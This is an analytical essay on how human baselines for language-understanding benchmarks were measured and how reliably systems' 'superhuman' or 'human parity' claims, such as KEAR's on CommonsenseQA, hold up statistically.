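SuperGLUE is a harder successor to GLUE with ten tasks, and SQuAD is the Stanford reading test described earlier. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, traced how researchers had obtained the human scores for both. They found different procedures even within SuperGLUE, whose leaderboard shows all the human scores in a single row:

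| Test | People | Questions answered | Summary | Preparation or screening | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE: RTE | 5 per question | 500 of 3,000 | Majority vote | 20 practice questions, 65% to pass | $17 |
| SuperGLUE: WiC | 4 in all | 300 of 1,400 | Average | No dictionary definitions | Not stated |
| SuperGLUE: MultiRC | 4 | All 166 | Majority vote | Native speakers | Not stated |
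| SuperGLUE: ReCoRD | 2,257 in all | All 10,000 | Not stated | Good record on earlier jobs | $3.60 |
| SuperGLUE: six other tasks | 5 per question | 100 per task | Majority vote | 30 practice questions, median score to pass | $23.75 |
| SQuAD 1.1 | At least 3 per question | All | One person's answer, checked against the others' | Not stated | $9 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 4.8 per question on average | All | Majority vote | Not stated | $10.50 |

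The table follows the paper's text for the other six tasks, although an appendix gives 146 questions for one of them, a set of pronoun puzzles.

For those six tasks, *SuperGLUE* (2019) selected workers more strictly than Nangia and Bowman had. Workers checked each practice answer against the correct one, and only those who scored at or above the median could go on to the real test. A median cutoff excludes about half of the candidates, however well they do, so the human baseline for these tasks is a vote among the better half.

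Two of the six have a human score of 100%. For COPA, a test of causes and effects, this score comes from 100 questions. The standard error formula gives zero for a perfect score, which is too optimistic. A perfect score on 100 questions does not rule out an error rate of nearly 3%, since a panel with a true accuracy of 97% would still get all 100 right about 5% of the time. Sakaguchi and colleagues list an earlier human score of 99% for COPA.

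The most glaring problem, according to Declerck and colleagues, is that people and systems answered different sets of questions. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, people answered 100 questions and systems answered all 3,245. This is less serious than it sounds if the 100 were chosen at random, because the choice then favours neither side. But the small sample makes the human figure imprecise, with a standard error of about 3.1 points for a score of 89%. A paired test would also require scoring the systems on the same 100 questions.

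The procedure for SQuAD 1.1 is more likely to have put people at a disadvantage. It treated one worker's answer as the human prediction and the other workers' answers as correct. Workers had to mark the shortest answer in the passage, so two people who understood it equally well could still mark slightly different words. The researchers also advised them to do five questions in two minutes. For SQuAD 2.0, they asked workers to spend a minute on each question and took a majority vote. This should have raised the human score, so it doesn't measure the same thing as the SQuAD 1.1 score.

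Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay also depressed some scores. On ReCoRD, a reading test where workers earned $3.60 an hour, people scored 91.7 and the best system 96.4. Careless work is a plausible explanation, but the evidence for it is thin. The best-paid workers, at $23.75 an hour, scored 89.0 on BoolQ, also below the best system's 92.4. The tasks differ in difficulty as well as pay, so isolating the effect of pay would require offering similar people different rates for the same questions. The researchers also suggest that pay, which is unknown for MultiRC, might explain an 18.2% human error rate on that test. But the human score of 81.8 is an F1 score, not an accuracy, so it does not mean that people got 18.2% of the answers wrong.

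WiC is unusual because its human score is an average. Its questions ask whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Four people each answered 100 questions and scored between 79% and 82%, which gave a baseline of 80%. A majority vote would probably have scored higher, though perhaps not by much, since some of the reference answers are disputable. When Declerck and colleagues put six WiC questions to 25 people at a language technology conference, 14 of them thought that "line" had different meanings in "the line was dead" and "a dedicated line". The reference answer is that the meanings are the same, so the majority vote would have been marked wrong.

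### Average, majority, expert or best

The same people can produce very different human baselines. Suppose that five people score 95%, 90%, 85%, 80% and 75% on a test of two-choice questions. Their average is 85%, and the best of them scores 95%. If their mistakes were independent, a majority vote would score 97.7%, and counting a question as correct when at least one of the five gets it right would give a score of nearly 100%. A system that scores 90% is above the average but below the other three baselines.

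Human scores on Winograd problems have been higher when the testing procedure favoured people more. These problems are puzzles such as "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too large", in which the reader must work out what "it" refers to. In a 2015 study by David Bender, crowd workers averaged 92.1% on the original puzzles. Sakaguchi and colleagues found 96.5% with their own workers. The workers who took SuperGLUE's true-or-false version scored 100%, after practice and selection and with five workers voting on each answer. The questions and workers differed between studies, so the whole eight-point rise cannot be attributed to voting and selection.

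Each of these figures has a legitimate use. An average suits a claim about what a typical person can do. An expert's score is more useful to someone who would otherwise hire an expert. A majority vote better indicates which answers people would settle on together, and so how high a score the answer key allows. Readers can be misled when a table labels one of these figures only "human" and leaves them to guess what it measures. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, asks for a brief justification when the human figure is neither a mean nor the same measure as the model's.

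Newer benchmarks have the same problem. SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 everyday reasoning and trick questions, has a human baseline of 83.7% from nine people, who answered only some of the questions according to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*. The leaderboard used to show the human score in its top row, above Gemini 3 Pro Preview at 76.4%. The best model later reached 81.9%, and the organisers have since crossed out the statement that people outperform every model tested.

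With so few participants, the choice of people matters as much as the choice of questions. If the 83.7% is an average of nine scores, and we assume that such scores typically vary by 10 points from person to person, its standard error from this source alone is 10/√9, or 3.3 points. The 95% range would be about 76% to 91%, which is slightly wider than usual because nine people give only a rough estimate of how much scores vary. With any realistic spread, nine other people could easily have averaged below 81.9%, or several points above 83.7%.

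ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI, has had two human baselines, 60% and 100%. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* (2025) reports that the average person scores 60%. It also reports that at least two people solved each task within two attempts, which is the basis for the 100% figure. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed* calculates a lower average for the 120 tasks in one of the evaluation sets. Nine or ten people tried each task and about 4.8 of them solved it, which implies an average of 53% or less. GPT-5.2 has passed that level. Little is known about how the organisers recruited the 407 participants.

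The two lines are compatible. If nine people each had a 53% chance of solving any task, at least two of them would solve it about 99% of the time. The 100% line is the human equivalent of pass@k, except that two attempts must succeed instead of one. It shows that people can solve each task, but not that one person could solve them all.

The organisers of its successor, ARC-AGI-3, changed their human baseline after publishing it. The benchmark consists of games and measures how efficiently a player completes each level compared with a human baseline. At first, the baseline for each level was the second-best person's result. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this made luck too important, because one unusually efficient run could set the standard. This is a form of the winner's curse. The scoring also capped each level at 100%, so a person who fell short of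 the baseline on one level finished below 100% overall, even if they easily beat it on all the others.

ARC Prize therefore changed the baseline to reflect more typical human play. Suppose a system needs 40 actions to finish a level, the second-best person needed 20 and a typical person needed 40. If the score were the ratio of human to system actions, the same play would score 50% under the old baseline and 100% under the new one.

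### What a rough baseline can establish

A defender of these figures could answer that a rough human score is enough to show that a task is easy for people. Talmor and colleagues wanted to show that CommonsenseQA was much easier for people than for the systems of 2018, and their evidence is good enough for that. The human vote scored 33 points higher than BERT-large, a gap of almost ten standard errors. Even if the individual workers had scored only 65.5%, the lowest figure in the illustrations above, they would have been about ten points ahead. On HellaSwag the gap was 48 points, and it would probably remain whether the human score was an average or a vote.

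A rough human baseline can also show whether a test works at all. When Nangia and Bowman published their study, no system on the GLUE leaderboard had done better on WNLI, a task based on Winograd problems, than a program that always gives the most common answer, which scores 65.1%. Several research papers suggested that the task must be broken. But crowd workers given 20 practice questions got 95.9% of the 145 test questions right. Even with a standard error of 1.6 points, this result showed that people could do the task, so the fault lay with the systems.

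This defence works as long as the gap is large. CommonsenseQA's human figure was precise enough to compare people with a system at 55.9%, but 100 questions are too few to tell with any confidence whether a system at 86% or 90% is above or below human performance. Talmor and colleagues did not need to plan for such systems in 2018, but later researchers kept using their figure after the gap had narrowed.

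A better measurement would not have been expensive. If each answer takes 30 seconds and workers earn the $17 an hour that Nangia and Bowman paid, five answers to each of 100 questions cost about $70 in wages. Five answers to all 1,140 test questions would cost about $810 and reduce the standard error from 3.1 points to 0.9. Calculating the average worker's score would cost nothing extra, because it uses the same answers as the vote.

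## What does it mean when a system passes the human figure?

A human score on a leaderboard can serve as a reference point, a target or an upper limit. As a reference point, it helps readers interpret other scores. BERT-large's 55.9% on CommonsenseQA looks poor beside the human score of 88.9%, but would look respectable if people had scored 60%. As a target, it shows developers how much their systems still have to improve, and people often call a benchmark "solved" once a system reaches it. As an upper limit, it would be the best score possible through real understanding, so any system above it would have to be better than people at the task itself.

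A rough human score is good enough as a reference point but not as a target. Even a perfectly measured score is not an upper limit, because people lose points for reasons that have little to do with ability.

### Why people lose points

Human workers lose some points through carelessness, such as clicking the wrong option when tired. A system isn't subject to fatigue, so it can gain those points without having more knowledge than the workers.

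Some human errors come from ambiguous questions. If two options are equally defensible, about half of the people will miss the reference answer, and a majority vote will also miss it about half the time. A system that has trained on other questions by the same writers may learn which kind of option they prefer.

The reference answer can also simply be wrong, so that people lose the point because they know the right answer. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and the reference answer is wrong for 50 of them, or 5%. A person and a system both take the test:

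| | Person | System |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to the 950 sound questions | 912 | 900 |
| Wrong reference answers chosen, out of 50 | 0 | 40 |
| Score | 91.2% | 94.0% |
| Correct answers to all 1,000 questions | 96.2% | 91.0% |

The system scores 2.8 points higher, although its answers are correct 5.2 percentage points less often. Someone who answered every question correctly would score 95.0%, and could score higher only by giving some wrong answers.

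In general, if e is the share of wrong reference answers, a is a system's accuracy on the sound questions and m is how often it picks the reference answer when that answer is wrong, then

score = (1 − e) × a + e × m

Wrong reference answers can therefore explain a lead of at most e, or 5 points in this example. They explain a lead that large only if the leader picks all of them and its rival picks none.

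A system can predict a question writer's wrong answers only if they follow a pattern or it has seen them before, so random slips don't help it. But ten people wrote more than 85% of CommonsenseQA, and the random split spread their questions over all three sets, so a writer's habits can recur in both the training and test questions.

### An audit of HellaSwag

Chizhov, Nee and colleagues (2025), in *What the HellaSwag?*, looked for faulty questions in HellaSwag's development set. They had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, check all 10,042 questions twice, first for grammar and sense, then for whether the reference answer was plausible and whether any other option was just as good. Some of the results:

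| Fault, in Claude's judgement | All questions (%) | Video captions (%) | How-to articles (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ungrammatical question text | 39.7 | 95.7 | 12.9 |
| Nonsensical question text | 4.9 | 11.7 | 1.7 |
| At least one nonsensical wrong option | 84.5 | 71.1 | 90.9 |
| Another option as good as the reference answer | 21.1 | 31.3 | 16.3 |
| No plausible option | 4.1 | 10.0 | 1.2 |
| Wrong reference answer | 3.7 | 5.5 | 2.8 |

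The last three rows matter most for the human figure, because they describe questions on which a sensible person could be marked wrong. Bad grammar adds noise but usually leaves the right answer recognisable. Wrong options are meant to be bad endings, although Chizhov and colleagues argue that an option that is absurd in itself makes the question trivial.

The 21.1% in the fourth row is probably too high. If people had split evenly between two equally good options on that many questions, they would have missed about half of them and scored no more than 89.5% on the test. Zellers and colleagues' workers scored 95.6% by majority vote, with a standard error of about one point, so Claude must have accepted many options that most people consider worse. The 3.7% could be too low, because the researchers told Claude which answer was supposed to be correct, and this may have made it too ready to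 agree.

The audit also shows that a model can score well on faulty questions. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 chose the reference answer on 83% of the questions for which Claude found no plausible option. The reference endings are the only ones that people wrote, so a model may be able to recognise them even when they make little sense.

### Right answers without the question

Chizhov and colleagues then removed the question text and showed ten models only the possible endings. Random guessing would give 25%, but Qwen 2.5 scored 70%, compared with 92% when it saw the question. OLMo 2, which is the same size, scored 50% without the question and 86% with it. Even Llama 3.2, with 1 billion parameters, scored 47% without the question and 62% with it. All ten models answered the same 18% of the questions correctly without seeing them.

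On average, 68% of a model's answers stayed the same when the question was removed. Chizhov and colleagues conclude that the question text plays no decisive role in those cases and that HellaSwag does not accurately measure common sense. This goes a little too far, because if only one ending makes sense, a careful reader would also choose it with or without the question. Including the question raised Qwen's score by 22 points, so the model did use it. Still, the result shows that a model can get most of its score from the endings alone.

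Length is one of the cues. Llama 3.2 was right 72% of the time when the correct ending was the longest, and 59% of the time when a wrong ending was the longest.

The researchers kept 1,525 questions, about 15% of the original set, and called the cleaned version GoldenSwag. They removed questions with the faults Claude had found in the question text or reference answer, with ungrammatical wrong options, or with options that differed too much in length. They also removed questions that at least seven of the ten models could answer without the question text. The large models scored higher on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, and the small ones scored lower. Without the question text, the small models fell below chance, partly because the filter had removed many of the questions they got right that way.

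Other language tests have similar weaknesses, and Declerck and colleagues review several. Some tests ask whether one sentence follows from another. Models that never see the first sentence still do surprisingly well, because the crowd workers who wrote the second often gave the answer away with a word such as "not". BERT appeared nearly as accurate as people on this task, but fell to chance or below on questions designed to make such cues misleading. BART's accuracy at answering trivia questions from memory dropped from 76% to under 2% when neither the question nor its answer had appeared in its training set.

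### Reworded questions

If a model understands a situation, it should be able to answer other questions about it. *HellaSwag-Pro* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 11,200 variants of 1,600 questions in English and Chinese. A language model drafted the variants and people checked them.

In one of the original questions, a woman bends down and grips a barbell, and the right ending is that she lifts it over her head. There are seven kinds of variant. Some only rephrase the text. Others ask why she did it, put the sentences in the wrong order, or give the ending and ask what came before. Harder ones change the story so that a different ending fits, remove the information needed to answer, or ask what she will *not* do next.

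| English questions | Original (%) | Variants (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.6 | 96.0 |
| GPT-4o | 88.6 | 70.2 |
| Claude 3.5 | 85.1 | 66.0 |
| Qwen-Max | 87.6 | 62.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 87.8 | 60.7 |

GPT-4o was 7 points behind people on the original questions and 26 points behind on the variants. Rephrasing alone barely lowered accuracy, so the models had not just memorised the exact wording. Negated questions were the hardest, with an average accuracy of 9%. This is far below chance, which suggests that the models kept choosing what usually happens next and ignored the negation.

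Part of the drop came from how the researchers asked the questions. In the basic test, an open model's answer was the ending it gave the highest probability, a method that favours familiar continuations. When they gave the open models from Chinese developers three examples and had them reason step by step, the average score on the English variants rose from 47% to about 63%.

The models in this experiment date from 2024, and none had matched the human score on the original questions. The results show that a model can score close to humans on one benchmark and fall much further behind them on related questions. They don't show whether a system that has passed the human score would have the same weakness.

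### Do people agree with Social IQA's answers?

*On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) collected answers from 117 people to 30 questions from each of nine benchmarks. Participants rated every option from 0 to 100 instead of picking one, and the researchers counted the highest-rated option as the answer. On Social IQA, these answers matched the reference answer 68% of the time, compared with the 84.4% that Sap and colleagues reported for people. The average over all nine benchmarks was about 70%.

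In one Social IQA question, Jan searches a house at night for fear of a robber. The question asks why, and the options are "be safe", "was afraid of criminals" and "secure". The reference answer is "was afraid of criminals", but most participants rated all three options as very likely. Someone who rates "be safe" slightly higher than the reference answer has not misunderstood the situation.

Some of the 32% of human answers that didn't match the reference were careless or reflected near-ties between good options, so the 68% does not mean that 32% of the reference answers are wrong. The figure also comes from only 30 questions, with an average of six people answering each. Its standard error is 3.5 points if the 180 answers are independent, and up to 8.5 points if people who saw the same question always agreed.

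The difference from the original 84.4% may also come from the scoring. If three people each match the reference answer 68% of the time, make independent mistakes and spread their other answers evenly across the remaining options, a majority vote with random tie-breaking would score about 79%. If Sap and colleagues took such a vote, the vote and sampling error could account for the whole difference.

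Whether a system seems to pass the human figure depends on which figure is used. A system that scores 80% on Social IQA would be 12 points above Ying and colleagues' participants but 4 points below the original human figure.

### Scores in 2026

General-purpose models now score close to the human line on three of the commonsense benchmarks. Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *General Decision Models*, tested nine configurations of such models on 200 questions from each. The test answers for all three benchmarks are withheld, so the samples must come from questions with public answers, most likely the development sets. The table compares the best of the nine with the human line, using the development figure where there is one:

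| Benchmark | Best model | Score (%) | People (%) | Difference (points) | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | Qwen3.8-27B | 90.5 | 88.9 | +1.6 | 3.8 |
| HellaSwag | GPT-6-Luna | 95.5 | 95.7 | -0.2 | 1.8 |
| WinoGrande | Qwen3.8-27B | 92.5 | 94.1 | -1.6 | 2.0 |

None of the differences is as large as its standard error. Picking the best of nine models also makes the scores slightly too high. On this evidence, current models match the human panels on these three benchmarks but don't clearly beat them.

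Qwen wrote out its reasoning before answering, while Duan and colleagues asked the two GPT-6 models to answer without reasoning. Both GPT-6 models scored 86.5% on CommonsenseQA. Reasoning raised Qwen's WinoGrande score from 73.5% to 92.5%, so GPT-6-Luna's 89.5% on that benchmark might also rise with reasoning. On HellaSwag, reasoning raised Qwen's score by only half a point, to 89.5%.

The newest PIQA results come from much weaker models. *Think Twice* (2026), a technical report on the Metis-1.6 models, compares small open models that have not been trained to follow instructions. They scored between 76% and 82% on PIQA, at least 13 points below the human score of 94.9%. The same models scored at most 71% on WinoGrande, more than 20 points below Qwen3.8-27B, so their PIQA scores are weak evidence of what the best models could do.

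CommonsenseQA scores have risen little since 2021. That year, an ensemble trained on the benchmark's own questions scored 89.4% on the hidden test. In 2026, far more capable models score between 75% and 90.5% on the sample without such training. One likely reason is that some of the questions models still get wrong have no clear answer. A model that hasn't trained on CommonsenseQA also hasn't learned its question writers' habits, so it would do worse on those questions.

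### The dispute over "superhuman"

On a language leaderboard, "superhuman" usually means scoring higher than a group of crowd workers, whereas it meant better than the best person when a computer beat the world chess champion. Declerck and colleagues argue that claims of superhuman language understanding lack an adequate basis, because the people and the systems did not take the same test under the same conditions. Systems could also exploit cues in the data that people would not notice.

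Faulty answer keys make the comparison less reliable. BoolQ's reference answer to whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel is "true", even though the passage explains that shower gel is an acceptable substitute for shampoo. In MultiRC, a reading test with several possible answers to each question, "mass of the object" is marked correct and "the object's mass" is marked wrong.

Declerck and colleagues also think that a system should be able to explain its answers before anyone calls it superhuman, which would help expose systems that rely on cues. But they acknowledge that people also find some of these answers hard to explain, and that a system can give a right answer with a wrong explanation. Explaining is a separate ability from answering, and comparing systems with people on it would require giving both the same test.

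On the other side, some of the leads are large. By 2023 the best systems were 7.8 points ahead of people on MultiRC, 8.3 on SQuAD 1.1 and almost 20 on RACE, the benchmark of school reading questions, where people ranked 21st. SimpleBench was designed to find questions on which people do better, but the SimpleBench paper says that language models beat non-specialists on the vast majority of text benchmarks. On SimpleBench itself, o1-preview scored 41.7%, about half the human score, but the project no longer claims that people outperform every model tested.

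Measurement faults could explain some of these leads more easily than others. On SQuAD 1.1, strict scoring of people's answers probably lowered the human score by several points. On RACE, wrong reference answers could explain the whole lead only if almost a fifth of the reference answers were wrong and the system had chosen nearly all of those wrong answers. Careless participants could also explain part of the RACE lead, but unless they were very careless, the best systems really were better at those questions than the people who took the test.

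Models have no such lead on the commonsense benchmarks, but the human baselines there may be too high. Most of them come from majority votes, and the average person would score lower. On CommonsenseQA, a model at 86.5% could therefore be far ahead of the typical worker but still below the workers' majority vote.

Declerck and colleagues accept that their criticism does not prove that people are still better. A fair comparison would need new measurements.

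### What a score above the line shows

A system that scores clearly above the human figure has matched the answer key more often than a particular group of people did. Benchmark makers often include a human score to show that people do better at the task, and the benchmark can no longer show that. Matching the key may also be what a user needs. If a website wants to merge duplicate questions by its own rules, a system that has learned those rules is more useful than a newcomer who hasn't.

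Scoring above the human figure doesn't show that a system thinks like a person. Ying and colleagues distinguish "human-level" performance, which means a score equal to or higher than people's, from "human-like" behaviour, which includes making similar mistakes and showing similar uncertainty. On a question like the one about Jan and the robber, a human-like system would rate all three options as likely, even though only one is scored as correct.

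A high score on these benchmarks also doesn't guarantee common sense in other tasks. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) tested 23 open models on HellaSwag, PIQA, Social IQA and WinoGrande, and on eight other tasks that call for everyday reasoning. The benchmarks predicted performance well on two of the eight, one about people's false beliefs and one about whether a sequence of physical events is possible, but were poor predictors overall. A model's rank on a commonsense benchmark differed from its rank on another task by an average of six places, compared with 7.7 for two random orderings of 23 models. Some of the other tasks had only 31 to 64 questions, so part of the disagreement is noise.

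### Why small differences near the top mean little

Gevers and Daelemans also compared each benchmark with a cleaned or reworded version. GoldenSwag and the revised versions of PIQA and Social IQA ranked the models in much the same order as the originals, but WinoWhat, a paraphrased version of WinoGrande, did not. None of the revisions was reliably better than its original at predicting performance on the other tasks. Faulty questions therefore had little effect on the order of these models.

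These models ranged from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, so many of them differed widely in ability. The best systems are much closer together, and the score formula shows why faulty questions matter more for them. The difference between two systems' scores is

(1 − e) × (difference in a) + e × (difference in m)

Suppose 5% of a benchmark's reference answers are wrong, and one system gets 60% of the sound questions right while another gets 70%. The sound questions put the better system 9.5 points ahead. Even if the weaker system picks the wrong reference answers 30 percentage points more often, it gains back only 1.5 points.

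Now suppose the two systems get 98% and 99% of the sound questions right. The better one leads by only 0.95 points on these, so the same 1.5 points from wrong reference answers put its rival ahead. As systems approach 100% on the sound questions, their scores on them converge, and the ranking depends increasingly on whose answers match the mistakes in the key.

HellaSwag is close to this point. On Duan and colleagues' sample, GPT-6-Luna scored 95.5% and GPT-6-Sol scored 94.0%, a difference of three questions out of 200. If the sample is typical of the development set, Claude would disagree with the reference answer on about seven of the 200 questions and find no plausible option in about eight.

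## What did the 2021 claim of human parity on CommonsenseQA rest on?

In November 2021 Microsoft's KEAR system scored 89.4% on CommonsenseQA's hidden test set, half a point above the human figure of 88.9%. In *Human Parity on CommonsenseQA*, Xu and colleagues wrote that KEAR had surpassed human performance for the first time. Microsoft's announcement, *Azure AI milestone*, made the slightly stronger claim that KEAR "performs better than people answering the same question". However, the human figure was based on 100 questions, while KEAR's score was based on 1,140.

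### What KEAR adds to a question

KEAR, short for Knowledgeable External Attention for commonsense Reasoning, uses ordinary language models and changes only what they read. It scores each of the five options separately, after adding three kinds of text to the question and the option:

- **A fact from ConceptNet**, the knowledge graph behind the benchmark. If ConceptNet links the question's source concept directly to the option, KEAR adds that link, such as "dog desires bone". Otherwise it adds one of the option's links to some other concept. It picks the link with the highest value of w × N/Nᵣ, where w is ConceptNet's confidence in the link, N is the number of links from the option and Nᵣ is the number of those with the same relation. This favours rarer relations.
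- **Dictionary definitions** of the source concept and the option, from Wiktionary.
- **Ten similar questions** from the training data, with their correct answers.

One question is "What is a treat that your dog will enjoy?", and the options are "salad", "petted", "affection", "bone" and "lots of attention". DeBERTa, one of the language models in KEAR, chose "lots of attention" on its own. KEAR chose "bone" with the added text, which included the training question "What do dogs like to eat?" and its answer, "bones".

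Xu and colleagues measured the effect of each kind of text on the development set:

| Added text | ELECTRA-large (%) | DeBERTa-xxlarge (%) | DeBERTaV3-large (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.1 | 83.8 | 84.6 |
| Dictionary definitions | 83.8 | 84.0 | 85.1 |
| ConceptNet facts | 85.2 | 86.4 | 86.7 |
| Similar training questions | 84.0 | 86.4 | 87.1 |
| All three | 88.7 | 90.8 | 91.2 |

All three together raised accuracy by 6.6 to 7.0 points, which is at least 80 more correct answers on the 1,221 questions. The scores are somewhat too high, because the team reported the best of three seeds and used the development set to choose training settings and the best of ten passes through the training data. This affects every row, so most of the inflation should cancel in the differences. The bottom row may be the best of the final system's 12 seeds instead of the best of three, but with the 0.45-point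 spread found for RoBERTa, that would add only about 0.35 points.

### From 48 networks to one score

For the final system, the team trained the three kinds of network in the table and DeBERTa-xlarge with 12 seeds each, which gave 48 networks. They ranked these by development accuracy and tried a majority vote of the top two, the top three and so on. The vote of the top 39 did best, with 93.4%.

Choosing the size of the vote this way probably added little to the score, because votes of similar size share nearly all their members and must have scored almost the same. Even if the 48 candidates had made independent errors, choosing the best would have raised the score by only about 1.6 points, according to the formula for the best of k runs.

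The list of members also shows how much the seeds mattered. All 12 ELECTRA networks made the top 39, but one of the 12 DeBERTa-xxlarge networks did not. It therefore scored no higher than any of the ELECTRA networks, the best of which reached 88.7%. The best DeBERTa-xxlarge network reached 90.8%, so two networks of the same kind were at least 2.1 points apart, about four times KEAR's lead over people.

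On the hidden test set, the vote scored 89.4%, 4.0 points below its development score. The single-network entry scored 86.1%, a drop of 5.1 points if it was the network that scored 91.2% on the development set. Both drops are normal for CommonsenseQA. Choosing models by their development scores and having an easier development set probably both contribute. The vote may have dropped less because it depends less on any one lucky run.

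The development scores would have supported a much stronger claim, since DeBERTa-xxlarge and DeBERTaV3 each beat the human figure without a vote. On the test set, the single network scored 2.8 points below the human figure, and only the vote of 39 networks exceeded it.

Xu and colleagues put the human score in the ensemble column of their results table and explain that it comes from a vote of five workers. A vote of networks is a fairer comparison for that score than a single network, although the team had dropped its nine weakest networks and nobody had screened the workers. The single network may still have beaten the average worker, whose score is unknown.

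### A lead of six questions

KEAR's lead of 0.5 points is about six of the 1,140 test questions. The standard error is 0.91 points for KEAR's score and 3.14 for the human score. The people and KEAR answered different sets of questions, so the standard error of the difference is

√(0.91² + 3.14²) = 3.3 points

The lead is therefore about 0.15 standard errors. The 95% range for the true difference runs from 5.9 points worse than a five-person vote to 6.9 points better. If KEAR and the vote were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap of at least half a point in either direction almost 90% of the time. KEAR would have needed to score about 95% to be significantly ahead.

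Most of the uncertainty comes from the small human sample, but a larger sample would not have been enough to support the claim. Even if the human score of 88.9% were exact, KEAR's lead would be only about half the standard error of its own score.

The single network's 2.8-point shortfall is not significant either. "Parity" therefore describes the result better than "surpasses", provided readers take it to mean that KEAR was within six or seven points of the human vote.

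### Four options instead of five

KEAR may also have had an easier task than the workers. It uses ConceptNet, and Tel-Aviv University warns that systems that do so may be able to rule out the invented option. *Commonsense Knowledge in Word Associations and ConceptNet* (2021), which compares ConceptNet with a collection of word associations, likewise notes that the way the benchmark was built gives ConceptNet "an inherent advantage".

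Unlike the other four options, the invented one often has no direct link to the source concept. The fact that KEAR's retrieval rule adds to an option includes the source concept if the two are directly linked, and a different concept if they are not. In the training questions, an option without a direct link should almost never be right, so a network could learn to reject such options without knowing anything about the question's subject.

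Both worked examples in the KEAR paper fit this pattern. In the dog question, ConceptNet lists every option except "salad" as something a dog desires. In the other question, "What has a surface with many sides?", ConceptNet links "surface" to "tetrahedron", "object", "geometry problem" and "lake", but not to "triangle". Xu and colleagues write that the graph rules out "salad" because dogs don't desire salads, and "triangle" because triangles have no surface. A simpler explanation for the missing links is that workers invented these two options. Ruling out "salad" would not have been enough to answer the dog question, because DeBERTa's original wrong choice, "lots of attention", does have a link.

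The way the team prepared its data could strengthen the cue. Xu's instructions for KEAR's code include a step that adds the most frequent relations in each question. Since four of the five options share a relation by design, the most frequent one will often be the relation that the question came from. DEKCOR, the team's previous system, used only ten of ConceptNet's relations. Xu and colleagues (2020) chose these ten because many of the others are weak. Talmor and colleagues list the same ten as the most common in CommonsenseQA, where they account for 96% of the questions.

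A rough calculation gives an upper bound on how much this shortcut could help. Without added text, DeBERTaV3 missed 15.4% of the development questions. If its wrong answers were spread evenly over the four wrong options, it chose the one the worker wrote on about 3.9% of the questions, so always rejecting that option could gain at most 3.9 points. The ConceptNet facts alone added 2.1 points, all of which could come from the shortcut. KEAR's full gain of 6.6 points is too large to come from the shortcut alone, but KEAR's lead over people is so small that even a modest benefit from the shortcut would account for it.

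There is some evidence that ConceptNet helps systems mainly through its pattern of links. In *GNN is a Counter?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) gave RoBERTa a simple add-on that counts the types of link between the concepts in a question and an answer, with no information about what the concepts mean. It raised RoBERTa's accuracy on the in-house test set from 68.7% to 73.6%, slightly above the 73.4% of QA-GNN, which processes the same graph with a much more complex network.

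The shortcut would produce that result, but links also help where the shortcut does not exist. The elementary science questions in OpenBookQA are based on a book of 1,326 facts instead of ConceptNet. On these questions, a version of the counter that learns a weight for each type of link raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 64.8% to 70.3%. An answer with more links to the question may simply be more likely to be right. Measuring how much KEAR gained from the shortcut would require testing it on questions whose wrong options all come from ConceptNet.

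### Help from the benchmark's own questions

The similar training questions also gave KEAR help specific to CommonsenseQA. The team tried searching CommonsenseQA's training set alone and a pool of 17 datasets that includes it. With DeBERTaV3, accuracy was 87.0% using the training set alone and 87.1% using the whole pool, so questions by the same small group of writers were enough for nearly all of the 2.5-point gain. With ELECTRA, accuracy was lower using the pool (82.8%) than using the training set alone (84.0%).

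Systems may be able to use more than general knowledge to answer these questions, because workers wrote them in threes, like the river questions, and each of the three shared options is right for only one question. The random split put about 80% of the questions in the training set, so it will often contain at least one question from the same three as a test question. A system trained on the river question whose answer is "waterfall" could learn to reject that option for the other two.

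The published scores don't show whether KEAR learned to do this. BERT-large apparently did not, since it scored 7.7 points lower on the random split than on the one that keeps all questions about a source concept in the same set. But BERT-large could use only what it had retained from the training questions, whereas KEAR also receives the most similar ones as input. Testing KEAR on both splits would show how much it depends on those retrieved questions.

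Searching the training set makes the comparison with people less equal, because Talmor and colleagues mention no similar help for the workers. It is still a legitimate way to improve a system, and every fine-tuned system learns from the training questions in some form.

### The gain over earlier systems

KEAR's improvement on earlier systems is much better established than its lead over people. DEKCOR held the previous record for both single models and ensembles:

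| Entry | DEKCOR (%) | KEAR (%) | Gain (points) | Gain (questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 80.7 | 86.1 | 5.4 | about 62 |
| Ensemble | 83.3 | 89.4 | 6.1 | about 70 |

KEAR and DEKCOR answered the same hidden test questions, so the small human sample does not affect KEAR's gains over DEKCOR. The paired test would be least favourable to KEAR if the two systems never missed the same question, but even then z would be above 3 for the single models and nearly 4 for the ensembles. DEKCOR also used ConceptNet, so it had access to the same shortcut, although KEAR may have made better use of it. KEAR's ensemble had 39 networks and DEKCOR's had seven, but the gain is almost as large for single models.

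Much of the gain comes from a better language model rather than the added text. DEKCOR used ALBERT, while KEAR's best single network used DeBERTaV3. On the development set, DeBERTaV3 scored 84.6% without added text, almost the same as DEKCOR's 84.7% with ConceptNet facts and definitions. ALBERT without added text scored 78.9% in the DEKCOR paper and 81.2% in the KEAR paper. The change of language model therefore accounts for 3.4 to 5.7 points of the 6.5-point difference between the two systems' development scores, leaving 0.8 to 3.1 points for KEAR's better use of outside knowledge.

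A vote of 39 networks, with access to the knowledge graph used to create the questions, scored about as well on CommonsenseQA's hidden test as a vote of five crowd workers had on 100 questions. KEAR also beat the previous best system by more than five points, both with and without a vote.

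## What should a leaderboard report to support a comparison?

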